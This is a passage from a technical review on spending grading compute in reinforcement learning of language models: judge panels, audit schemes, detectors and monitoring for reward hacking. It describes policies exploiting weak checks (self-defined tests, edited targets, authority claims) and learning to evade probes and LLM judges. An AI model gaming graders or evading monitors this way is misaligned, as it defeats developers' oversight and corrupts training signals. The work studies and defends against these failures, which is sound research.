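
A panel did not prevent this, because judges from different developers often rejected the same right answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. An equally strict majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the trained policies refused to give 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Requiring all five judges to accept an answer would have rejected at least as many right answers, since it rejects everything a majority rejects.

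The errors that a panel can remove mattered less here. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so a vote would have blocked many of those answers. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had mostly memorized those answers one question at a time. But the shared doubt about former states carried over to questions the policy had never seen.

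A training run needed up to 30,720 verdicts from one judge, so a panel of five could need 153,600. The policies kept more of their knowledge under two alternatives that needed fewer grading calls. The first used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only judge. Neither policy then refused to answer any of the questions about capitals, though the researchers had not made Sonnet as strict as the small judges. The second rewarded answers that matched the majority of 32 samples from the untrained policy, which required generating 24,000 short answers once, before training. These policies refused only 9% and 11% of the capital questions, and on new questions they scored within 0.2 points, on average, of policies trained with the answer key.

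That second method avoided the collapse seen in other majority-vote training, perhaps because the votes came from the untrained policy and could not change during training. It also depends on how well the policy's confidence matches its accuracy. For one combination of policy and dataset, the policy was so overconfident that the method fell 3.4 points behind training with the answer key until the researchers required more of the samples to agree. Choosing how many must agree takes a small number of labeled answers.

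## Sending only some answers to the expensive grader

Most of the methods so far run the better grader on every rollout. A developer can instead run a cheap *weak check* on every rollout and a more reliable *strong check* on a fraction p of those that pass. If a strong check takes R times as much compute as a weak one, and a fraction f of rollouts pass the weak check, the grading compute per rollout, counted in weak checks, is

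1 + R × f × p

Using the strong check on everything would take R.

This saving depends on the weak check accepting nearly all right answers, because nobody rechecks the ones it rejects. The developer must also decide which passing rollouts to *audit* with the strong check, and what reward to give an exploit that the audit catches. In training runs by Li and colleagues, exploitation continued under both parts of the obvious policy, auditing at random and taking back the reward.

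### Why some strong checks are necessary

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training logs alone, without any strong checks, cannot guarantee that a developer will find exploits. The weak check gives the same rewards whether all the answers that pass it are right or some are wrong, so the policy gets the same updates and writes the same answers in both cases. Any alarm computed from the logs therefore goes off in both cases or in neither. Knowledge of the task can distinguish the two cases, but that information comes from outside the weak check, like the outside anchors that panels need.

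Moya and colleagues also tested how few audits might be enough. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, using a weak check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of answers passed the weak check, but only 2.2% were right. With a correction based on audits of every passing answer, 97.2% were right, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter of passing answers were audited.

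Their correction leaves the weak reward in place and adds a separate push against the exploits that the audits find. When Li and colleagues adapted it to a larger model and a programming task, it did not transfer well, and 65% of rollouts were exploits by the end of training. They point out that the unchanged weak reward keeps reinforcing exploits at every step.

### What a caught exploit should earn

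Li and colleagues change the reward itself. In one of their two tasks, the reward for passing the weak check, a, is 3.5, and the reward for an ordinary failure, b, is 0.5. The table shows the advantages for a hypothetical problem where four of the 16 rollouts are exploits, the other 12 are ordinary failures, and an audit catches all four exploits.

| Reward for a caught exploit | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure |
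|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 2.0 (half the gain removed) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Halving the gain from the exploit doesn't change the update, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also halves. Removing the gain makes all 16 rewards equal, so the group produces no update. The policy then stops learning the exploit from this group, but it isn't trained to avoid the exploit, and unaudited groups still reinforce it.

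The *reflected penalty* gives a caught exploit the reward 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. This turns the push toward the exploits into an equal push away from them. In a group like this one, any reward below b has the same effect after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A penalty of −0.25 also worked in one run. The full reflected penalty matters more when the algorithm skips that division, or when a group contains malformed answers, which earn 0. In both tasks 2b − a is negative, so no other rollout can score lower than a caught exploit.

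If the group also contains right answers, removing the gain is enough to give a caught exploit a negative advantage, but right answers are rare on hard prompts.

### Which answers to check

Like any false pass, an uncaught exploit gains most when few other rollouts in its group pass. With k passes among K rollouts, its advantage is again

√((K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (Kk))

The next table applies this to groups of 16 in which every pass is an exploit. Auditing a whole group takes k strong checks, and the reflected penalty flips each advantage from positive to negative, changing it by twice its size.

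| Passes in the group | Advantage of each exploit | Strong checks needed | Change per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1 | 7.50 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 8 | 1.94 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.50 |

Checking the only exploit in a group changes the update as much as making 15 checks on the group with 15 exploits. Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups in each batch by number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

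For example, a batch might have six groups with 1, 3, 5, 9, 11 and 11 passes, 40 in total, and a budget of 12 checks, or 30% of the passes. A developer who audits the groups with the fewest passes first uses nine checks on the first three groups. The fourth needs nine checks but only three remain, so the developer audits it with a probability of one-third, which keeps the average at 12 checks. If all 40 passes are exploits, their advantages add up to 39.0 without audits. Auditing the groups in random order on the same budget reduces the total to 15.6, and auditing those with the fewest passes first reduces it to about zero.

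Random audits do badly because an unaudited group of exploits pushes the policy toward exploiting as hard as an audited group pushes it away. If each group has probability p of being audited, the average push toward the exploit is 1 − 2p times its original strength, so the policy still learns the exploit unless the developer audits more than half of the groups.

Li and colleagues prove that their order is the best among designs that audit whole groups, choose those groups only by their number of passes, and use a fixed penalty. The proof also assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with more passes than in a group with fewer. This assumption can fail if exploits are much more common in groups where most rollouts pass.

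### Results on two programming tasks

The first task uses problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The weak check runs a test function that the policy, Qwen3-4B, can define itself, while the strong check runs the problem's real tests. In the second task, Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own file. The strong check compares the answer with the original numbers and target. Li and colleagues began auditing when about a quarter of the rollouts were exploits, and trained for 40 more steps. The table gives the share of exploits in the last ten steps. Every audited run used the reflected penalty.

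| Task and audit rule | Runs | Exploits at the end | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, no audits | 1 | 53% | 0 |
| LeetCode, a third of passes, groups in random order | 3 | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| LeetCode, a third of passes, lowest-pass groups first | 3 | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Countdown-Code, 28% of passes, groups in random order | 1 | 50% | 2,368 |
| Countdown-Code, 28% of passes, lowest-pass groups first | 1 | 0.1% | 1,403 |
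| Countdown-Code, every pass | 1 | 0.1% | 5,089 |

Lowest-first audits used fewer checks because the number of checks is a fraction of the number of answers that pass, and fewer answers pass once the exploits disappear. They also found more exploits per check from the start. In the first five steps on LeetCode, 55% to 63% of checks found an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% when answers were checked in random order.

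Stopping exploitation did not always make the policy better at the task. On new LeetCode problems, policies from the random-order runs cheated in about half or more of their answers, yet they solved about as many problems as the other policies when graded with the real tests. On new Countdown-Code problems, lowest-first audits raised accuracy by 5.3 points over random order. Compared with auditing every pass, lowest-first audits gave accuracy that was 2.1 points lower in one run, equal in another and 2.2 points higher in a third. In the run shown in the table, they used 28% as many strong checks as auditing every pass.

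The penalty for a caught exploit mattered as much as the order of the audits. On LeetCode, auditing the eight lowest-pass groups per step and only removing the gain left 46% exploits, while using the reflected penalty on the same number of groups left 0.04%. Even auditing every pass was unreliable when a caught exploit only earned the failure reward, with exploits at 1%, 8% and 21% in three runs. A developer could therefore run every strong check and get less protection than a third of those checks would provide with a better penalty.

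The audits must also cover enough answers to suppress exploitation. On LeetCode, auditing 20% of the passes suppressed it in both runs, but auditing 10% left it at 40% and 45%. With 10% audited, a heavier penalty of −11.5 suppressed exploitation for about 15 steps before it returned. Multiplying the audits' effect on the advantages by 3.1 worked better, leaving 0.04% exploits at the end of the only run with this change.

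The minimum budget probably depends on how established the exploit is. When Li and colleagues began auditing at step 120 instead of step 80, a 20% budget still left 31% exploits in a single pilot run. They could often predict whether a design would work by applying it to rollouts from the starting policy and checking whether the exploits' advantages summed to a positive or negative number. The sign predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction beforehand.

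### The saving when a strong check costs 50 times a weak one

Both checks in these experiments are quick programs, so the saving in compute was small. The counts from Countdown-Code show how large the saving would be if a strong check took 50 times as much compute as a weak one. Each run produced 10,240 rollouts.

| Grading | Strong checks | Compute, in weak checks | Relative to strong checks on everything |
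|---|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every rollout | 10,240 | 512,000 | 100% |
| Strong check on every pass | 5,089 | 264,690 | 52% |
| 28% of passes, random order | 2,368 | 128,640 | 25% |
| 28% of passes, lowest first | 1,403 | 80,390 | 16% |
| Choosing with the true labels | 648 | 42,640 | 8% |

The compute saved over the whole run depends on how much of it grading would take. Lowest-first audits cut the run's total compute by 42% if strong checks on every rollout would take half of it, but by only 15% if those checks would take 18%.

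The last row comes from a run in which Li and colleagues let the selection rule see which passes were exploits. This run matched lowest-first audits on exploitation and accuracy with fewer than half as many checks. No real selection rule has this information, but the result shows how many checks a better rule could still save.

### Auditing the groups with more passes

Li and colleagues contrast their order with the opposite one in *Audit the group, not the patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026), a blog post on grading coding agents. Sakib and colleagues give priority to groups with more passes because they have a different goal. They want to estimate the update that a full audit would produce, with as little random variation as possible.

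Their method corrects the advantages after GRPO has computed them. If a group has a chance q of an audit, then in the cases where the audit happens,

corrected advantage = weak advantage + (full-audit advantage − weak advantage) ÷ q

Groups without an audit keep their weak advantages. Dividing by q makes up for the skipped audits, so the average equals the result of a full audit, but individual updates can be far from that average. For example, with the reflected penalty and q = 0.28, each of four exploits in a group of eight has an advantage of +0.94 without an audit and −5.75 with one. These average to −0.94, which a full audit would always give.

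Sakib and colleagues measured this variation on stored attempts, without training a policy. Li and colleagues trained with the correction, giving each group the same chance of an audit. In Countdown-Code, exploits fell to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but accuracy on new problems ended 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with lowest-first audits. Since a full audit did about as well as lowest-first audits, the loss must come from the random variation rather than from the update that the correction is meant to approximate.

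In another run, Li and colleagues chose the audit probabilities to reduce this variation, using 1,000 groups in which they had checked every pass. These probabilities also favored groups with few passes, and using them recovered most of the lost accuracy. Neither team trained a policy with high-pass groups first, so that order could still be better for long software tasks.

The correction's one clear advantage is that it can work with few audits. With 10% of LeetCode passes audited, it brought exploits down to 0.8% in a single run, while lowest-first audits with the ordinary reflected penalty failed. A developer who can run very few strong checks may have to accept the correction's noisier updates.

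Dividing the penalty by p in the rewards, before GRPO normalizes them, is a worse idea. In Countdown-Code, this gives a caught exploit a reward of −5.94. If an audit catches one of four exploits in a group of eight, that low reward lowers the group's mean, and the three uncaught exploits each get an advantage of +0.59. With normalization on, 19% of rollouts were still exploits at the end, compared with 0.8% with it off.

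### When the strong check makes mistakes

Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is always right and that the policy cannot learn to fool it. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters for 40 steps and do not know whether exploitation would return with longer training. They also did not test a strong check that is expensive or unreliable, such as a reasoning judge, though developers most need to ration that kind of check.

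A false rejection does the most harm in the groups that lowest-first audits check first. If the only right answer among 16 passes the weak check but the strong check wrongly rejects it, the reflected penalty turns its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. A milder penalty gives the same −3.75 when the other 15 are ordinary failures, because GRPO rescales the rewards. Giving the answer the failure reward limits the damage to a lost update. A developer whose strong check often rejects right answers therefore faces a trade-off between the two kinds of error.

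A strong check can also give false passes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and found many not good enough to merge. A policy trained with such tests as its strong check could learn to write changes with flaws that the tests don't catch.

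A better check may also bring little benefit if the policy is not exploiting the weak one much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the hardened tests corrected the inflated scores but added little capability. An audit before training can help a developer judge whether a better check is likely to bring much benefit.

### Cheap detectors as a first filter

A detector that recognizes likely exploits could bring the number of strong checks closer to the 648 in the earlier table. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained one with only 14 million parameters on records of AI agents doing command-line tasks. The network turns each record into a list of 128 numbers, and a linear classifier estimates the probability of an exploit from those numbers.

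The detector caught 83% of the exploits in a test set of 690 records, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest records. On the 442 records also given to GPT-5.4, the detector caught 91% of the exploits and GPT-5.4 caught 71%, at the same rate of false alarms.

Belenky and colleagues estimate a roughly 10,000-fold difference in cost by comparing the price of a GPT-5.4 call with the price of the electricity to run a laptop. Counting operations is fairer. The detector processes at most 4,096 tokens, which takes about 0.1 trillion operations. A judge with 5.1 billion active parameters, such as gpt-oss-120b, needs about 100 trillion to process a record of 10,000 tokens. The judge therefore uses about 900 times as many operations as the detector, even before generating any output.

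Suppose that 300 of 1,000 weak passes are exploits and the detector performs as it did on the 690 records. It would flag 249 exploits and 35 honest rollouts. Sending those 284 to the strong check would catch 83% of the exploits, while 284 random checks would catch about 85 exploits, or 28%. The only harm from the false alarms would be 35 unnecessary strong checks, because the strong check clears the honest rollouts before they lose any reward.

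The 51 missed exploits are the larger problem, because they still receive full reward and the policy can learn to produce more like them. The detector looks easy to fool. When Belenky and colleagues had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning in neutral language without changing the commands, 7 of 30 exploits escaped detection. With the reasoning text removed, the detector caught 9% of exploits, and a version trained without that text caught 23%. In an artificial sequence of tokens, changing one token raised the estimated probability of an exploit from 0.3% to 88%. Belenky and colleagues did not train a policy against the detector.

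In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained policies against detectors on the LeetCode task that Li and colleagues also used. One detector was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations and so needs almost no extra compute. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B. They penalized the policy whenever a detector flagged a rollout, but most runs still ended in exploitation.

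The policies had learned to avoid detection. Against the probe, they first shifted toward exploits it already missed and later changed their internal activations so it missed more. Against the judge, they made exploits look innocent. The share of exploits followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

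Accuracy before training did not reliably predict which detector would work. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat the probe and the judge, even when the probe and the judge had been more accurate before training. A policy cannot learn to avoid random errors, as Egashira and colleagues' experiments with random grading errors also suggest.

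Stronger detectors helped somewhat, and more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason first improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs of the same task. The probe prevented exploitation when they repeated those runs with the same random seeds. With new seeds it still suppressed exploitation, but the policies again changed their activations to avoid the probe. A developer would also have to pay for the earlier runs.

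Using a detector only to choose which answers get the strong check avoids punishing honest answers by mistake, but the policy still has an incentive to avoid detection, because an unflagged exploit doesn't get the strong check. The developer can also run the strong check on a random sample of unflagged passes. In the example above, 51 of the 716 unflagged passes are exploits, so 100 random checks would find about seven. If that number rises during training, the policy is learning to get past the detector. The random checks mainly serve as a warning, since they are too rare to stop an exploit by themselves.

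A detector can also signal when to audit more heavily. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches training logs for the point when exploitation begins. The researchers planted known biases in an LLM judge so they could identify this point themselves, and their agent located it better than general coding agents did. The agent does not correct the exploits it finds, and the researchers tested it mostly with one 4-billion-parameter policy. Waiting for such a signal means running fewer strong checks early in training, but the pilot run from step 120 suggests that starting late may require a larger audit budget afterwards.

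## Testing whether the grading budget is large enough

A grader that resisted exploitation in a published experiment may still fail with a different policy or task, so a developer can test it in stages. Testing it on prepared answers takes a few hundred verdicts. Sampling the policy, running a pilot and monitoring the full run take more compute, but they can catch exploits that the prepared answers miss.

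### Grading answers of known quality

The first test needs no policy at all. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, models explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered, such as the user's role. A program could compute which of the ten features had really mattered, so every explanation had an exact true score. For each of 60 requests, the researchers prepared explanations of six kinds, including a faithful one, one with half of the relevant features and one padded with all ten features. They then measured two properties of each grader:

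selection error = how often it prefers the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half)

signed gap = the average of its score minus the true score

Next, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with each grader. The policy's true score started at 0.73. Where a table cell has two values, each comes from a separate training run.

| Grader | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with an update | Final true score |
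|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 93%, 84% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Accepts any list of features that settles the decision | 0.21 | +0.19 | 55%, 66% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the words "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.45 | +0.16 | 9% | 0.71 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | 100% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| LLM judge | 0.09 | −0.07 | 83% | 0.87 |

The second and fourth graders have almost the same selection error but fail differently. The second scored explanations too high, and the policy trained against it learned to pad them with irrelevant features. Scores from the fourth were too low on average, and its random mistakes weakened the training signal. The third gave nearly every rollout full marks, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to use and learning stopped.

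With an LLM judge, this test takes about 360 verdicts if each request has one explanation of each kind. That is 0.4% of the verdicts in a run of 96,000 rollouts.

The test predicts the kind of failure better than its size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different training software, the second grader still did harm, but the loss relative to the exact grader fell from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10. None of the several explanations they tested explained the difference. Their formula for predicting damage also uses the share of steps with an update, which they suggest estimating from a short pilot. They fitted the formula with shares from complete runs, so they have not shown that a short pilot is enough.

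Open-ended tasks have no exact score, so a developer can instead damage good answers in known ways, for example by padding them or inserting false claims, and see how the grader scores them. This finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test.

### Predicting which exploit the policy will find

A judge may have many weaknesses, and the policy will not find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first by combining a test of the judge with samples from the policy:

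exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

They studied 14 kinds of empty answer to maths problems, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. To measure how often judges accepted these answers, they gave each judge one example of each kind on 471 problems, which required about 6,600 verdicts per judge. To measure how often the policy wrote them, they sampled it 4,000 times, about 5% of the rollouts in one of their training runs.

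In one run with 256 rollouts per step, two patterns competed:

| Pattern | Share of rollouts | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority ("my advanced algorithms") | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claims to be correct and provable | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |

The policy exploited the first pattern, as the exposures predicted, even though the second fooled the judge more easily. Exploitation began at step 60, inside the predicted window of steps 44 to 153. In this setup, the number of steps before exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure.

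Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 (0.75% of rollouts) spread rapidly in those runs.

The judge tests took about 12 hours on an L4, a small data-center GPU. Pilots took another 25 GPU-hours, and the main runs took 175. Two follow-up experiments brought the total to about 242 GPU-hours, of which the judge tests were about 5%.

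In the tests, a judge's size was also a poor predictor of its resistance. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems. xVerify-0.5B, a small model trained to check answers, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. It was the most resistant of the seven judges on this task and, because it writes at most 16 tokens per verdict, also one of the least compute-intensive.

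Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of four runs designed to set exposure against acceptance, a second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although the second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, an answer that the judge accepts even more often gets a higher advantage. Developers should therefore take a pattern with high acceptance seriously even if the policy rarely produces it.

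Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy to produce exploits more often, because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 exploit categories. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find exploits outside the 14 categories, which this test cannot count.

### What a pilot can miss

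A pilot is a short training run with the real policy and grader. If it goes well, the developer can continue it, so the pilot wastes compute only when it fails.

The pilot needs hard prompts. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments, and the two experiments in each pair differed only in problem difficulty. The policy had solved the harder problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easier ones five to seven times. Exploitation appeared on the harder problems in seven pairs and never on the easier ones. False passes have less effect on easy prompts, so a pilot that uses easy prompts can make a weak judge look safe.

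A pilot can also miss an exploit if its starting policy is smaller or less capable than the one in the planned run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.02 points, within the noise, when trained with the grader that rewarded padding. A better-trained starting policy lost 0.09 points.

The hardest choice is how long to run the pilot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds a bonus of up to 0.5 to a judge's score when an answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. CHERRL also records the score without the bonus, so researchers can see when the policy starts to exploit it. In six runs, this happened at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, so a 60-step pilot would have missed it every time.

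Early data can still hint at how soon onset will come. Using only the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds that a good answer had the rewarded feature by the odds that a poor one did. This ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 in the three runs with the earliest onsets. It was 0.53 and 0.57 in the two with the latest, where the feature was self-praise. When a feature often accompanies good answers, reinforcing those answers also makes the feature more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. Six runs with one 4-billion-parameter policy are too few for a forecast, but they suggest that runs should be monitored for longer when the feature is rare among good answers.

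### Monitoring with a reference judge

During the full run, a developer can have a stronger judge grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare its scores with the training judge's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this every 25 steps with three reference judges and 300 prompts. When the policy was trained with a weak judge, the reference score peaked around the middle of the run while the training score was still rising.

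Each check took 300 × 3 = 900 reference verdicts, counting one request for a whole rubric as one verdict. The run produced about a million rollouts in 475 steps, or 53,000 between checks, so monitoring added only 1.7% to the number of verdicts. But reference verdicts cost more. If each costs k times as much as a training verdict, then

monitoring cost ÷ training-grading cost = (prompts × reference judges × k) ÷ (rollouts per step × steps between checks)

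In the screening test by Plesner and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 18 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B and 48 times as much as Gemma 4 31B. The table assumes that each of the three reference judges costs as much as Opus.

| Rollouts per step | Verdicts added | Price added, GPT-OSS-120B as training judge | Price added, Gemma 4 31B as training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 1.7% | 31% | 81% |
| 960 | 3.8% | 67% | 179% |
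| 256 | 14% | 251% | 670% |

With small batches, monitoring can cost more than the grading it checks. In the top row, it adds 31% to the grading bill, or about 5.5% to the cost of the whole run if grading takes 18% of the budget. These percentages are based on prices, and the difference in compute is probably smaller. The training judge must also grade the 300 answers, which adds 0.6% to the number of verdicts in the top row.

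Using one reference judge instead of three cuts the compute to a third and probably loses little, because each of the three judges agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Checking every 50 steps halves the remaining compute. Together, these changes bring the 31% down to 5%.

Reducing the number of prompts is riskier. If the change in score between two checks has a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, the average change has a standard error of 0.9 points with 300 prompts and 1.5 with 100. The policy trained under the weak judge lost only 1.5 points on HealthBench after its peak, so 100 prompts could easily miss such a decline. Using the same prompts every time and waiting for two poor checks in a row both reduce false alarms.

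An exploit can fool the reference judge as well as the training grader, as the invented refusal policies did in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues. The reference judge also cannot find a fault in the rubric while grading with it. To find one, judges must compare early and recent answers without the rubric, as in the comparisons that exposed the medical policy's decline. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges preferred the original model in these comparisons, and the trained policies won at most 37.6% of them. Comparing 300 pairs in both orders with three judges takes 1,800 requests, so a developer might do it only a few times per run.

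Sorting the existing verdicts by type of criterion takes almost no compute and can point to the same fault. In the medical policy, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% among those that reward an answer for including something, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, among those that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

### Monitoring without a judge

The *self-internalization gap* uses only the policy's own probabilities. The developer puts the rubric into the policy's prompt and samples 10 answers to each of 300 questions. The policy then computes how likely it finds each of those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

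gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write if it could see the rubric. When the policy drifts toward answers that only fool the judge, the gap stops closing or widens again.

Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the reference score was 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. With the weak medical judge, the two peaks coincided at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the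 gap peaked at step 325 and the reference score at step 400.

Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training score's peak. By this measure, stopping at the gap's peak would have prevented only a small loss of quality, although HealthBench showed a larger decline. The 7-billion-parameter run used 16 H100s for about a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, and ending it at step 250 would have saved nearly half of them. In practice the saving is a little smaller, because the developer needs a few more checks to be sure the peak has passed.

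The method needs no judge, but each check generates 3,000 answers and processes them twice more. If these answers are as long as the rollouts, then by the rule of thumb used earlier for the grading share, the checks add about 4% to the policy's operations in a run with 53,000 rollouts between checks. With 256 rollouts per step, they add about 35%.

The gap measures progress toward satisfying the rubric, so it misses faults in the rubric. Under the stronger judge, the gap was still closing near the end of training even though overall quality had fallen. It also doesn't identify the exploit, and it works only if the policy can follow the rubric when shown it. That condition held in these runs. With the rubric in the prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions and 0.65 on the science ones, more than any trained policy scored without it.

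### Finding the onset in the training log

After a check fails, the developer needs to know when the exploit appeared in order to choose a checkpoint to return to. In CHERRL, an AI agent investigates this using the stored prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, without being told which feature earned the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs and narrows down the step where it began to spread.

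They defined the true onset as the first step at which the average bonus passed a threshold and enough of the high-scoring answers had the feature. They calculated the onset for 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference. The best version of the agent was off by 4 to 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was off by 82 steps in the sixth, but the exploit spread so gradually in that run that the 12 combinations gave onsets between steps 301 and 443.

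A search used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about 5 cents. A simpler monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and used about 0.1 million tokens, but it raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

These searches took place after training had ended, so they do not show how early the agent would raise an alarm during a run. All six runs contained exploitation, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The agent can also misdescribe an exploit even when it locates the onset accurately. In one run, the policy had learned to add reassuring closing phrases. The agent's estimate was within seven steps of the actual onset, but it described the exploit as padding with commentary. A developer should therefore read the answers around the step the agent identifies before deciding what to repair.

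### What to change when a check fails

| Result | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Padded or wrong answers beat good ones before training | Judge or rubric | Regrade them with a stronger judge and the same rubric. If the mistakes remain, repair the rubric. |
| Nearly every group gets equal rewards | Prompts too easy or criteria too coarse | Use harder prompts or finer criteria. |
| The training score rises while the reference score stalls or falls | Judge | Stop, return to the best checkpoint and strengthen the judge. |
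| Both scores rise, but judges without the rubric prefer earlier answers | Rubric | Stop and add criteria for what the answers now do badly. |
| The self-internalization gap stops closing | Exploitation, or the policy has learned what it can | Pause and run one reference check to tell which. |
| Every score suddenly rises faster | Possibly an exploit that fools all the judges | Read the answers and test them against evidence from outside the judges. |
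| All scores level off together | Probably no exploitation | Stop. More grading compute is unlikely to help. |

Blocking only the exploit that a check has found is rarely enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a simple rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy exploited another pattern instead, 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other. In two further runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same one as before. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, so the developer should recalculate the exposures after a repair, before resuming.

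A replacement judge also needs testing on a set of answers that includes the exploit. The 300 answers from the failed check are a good choice because they include it and already have reference verdicts. Testing ten candidates on them takes 3,000 verdicts, and the developer can then choose the candidate that uses the least compute among those that reject what the reference judge rejected. Choosing by overall accuracy could lead to the wrong judge. Of two related judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, the one with the higher accuracy on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one.
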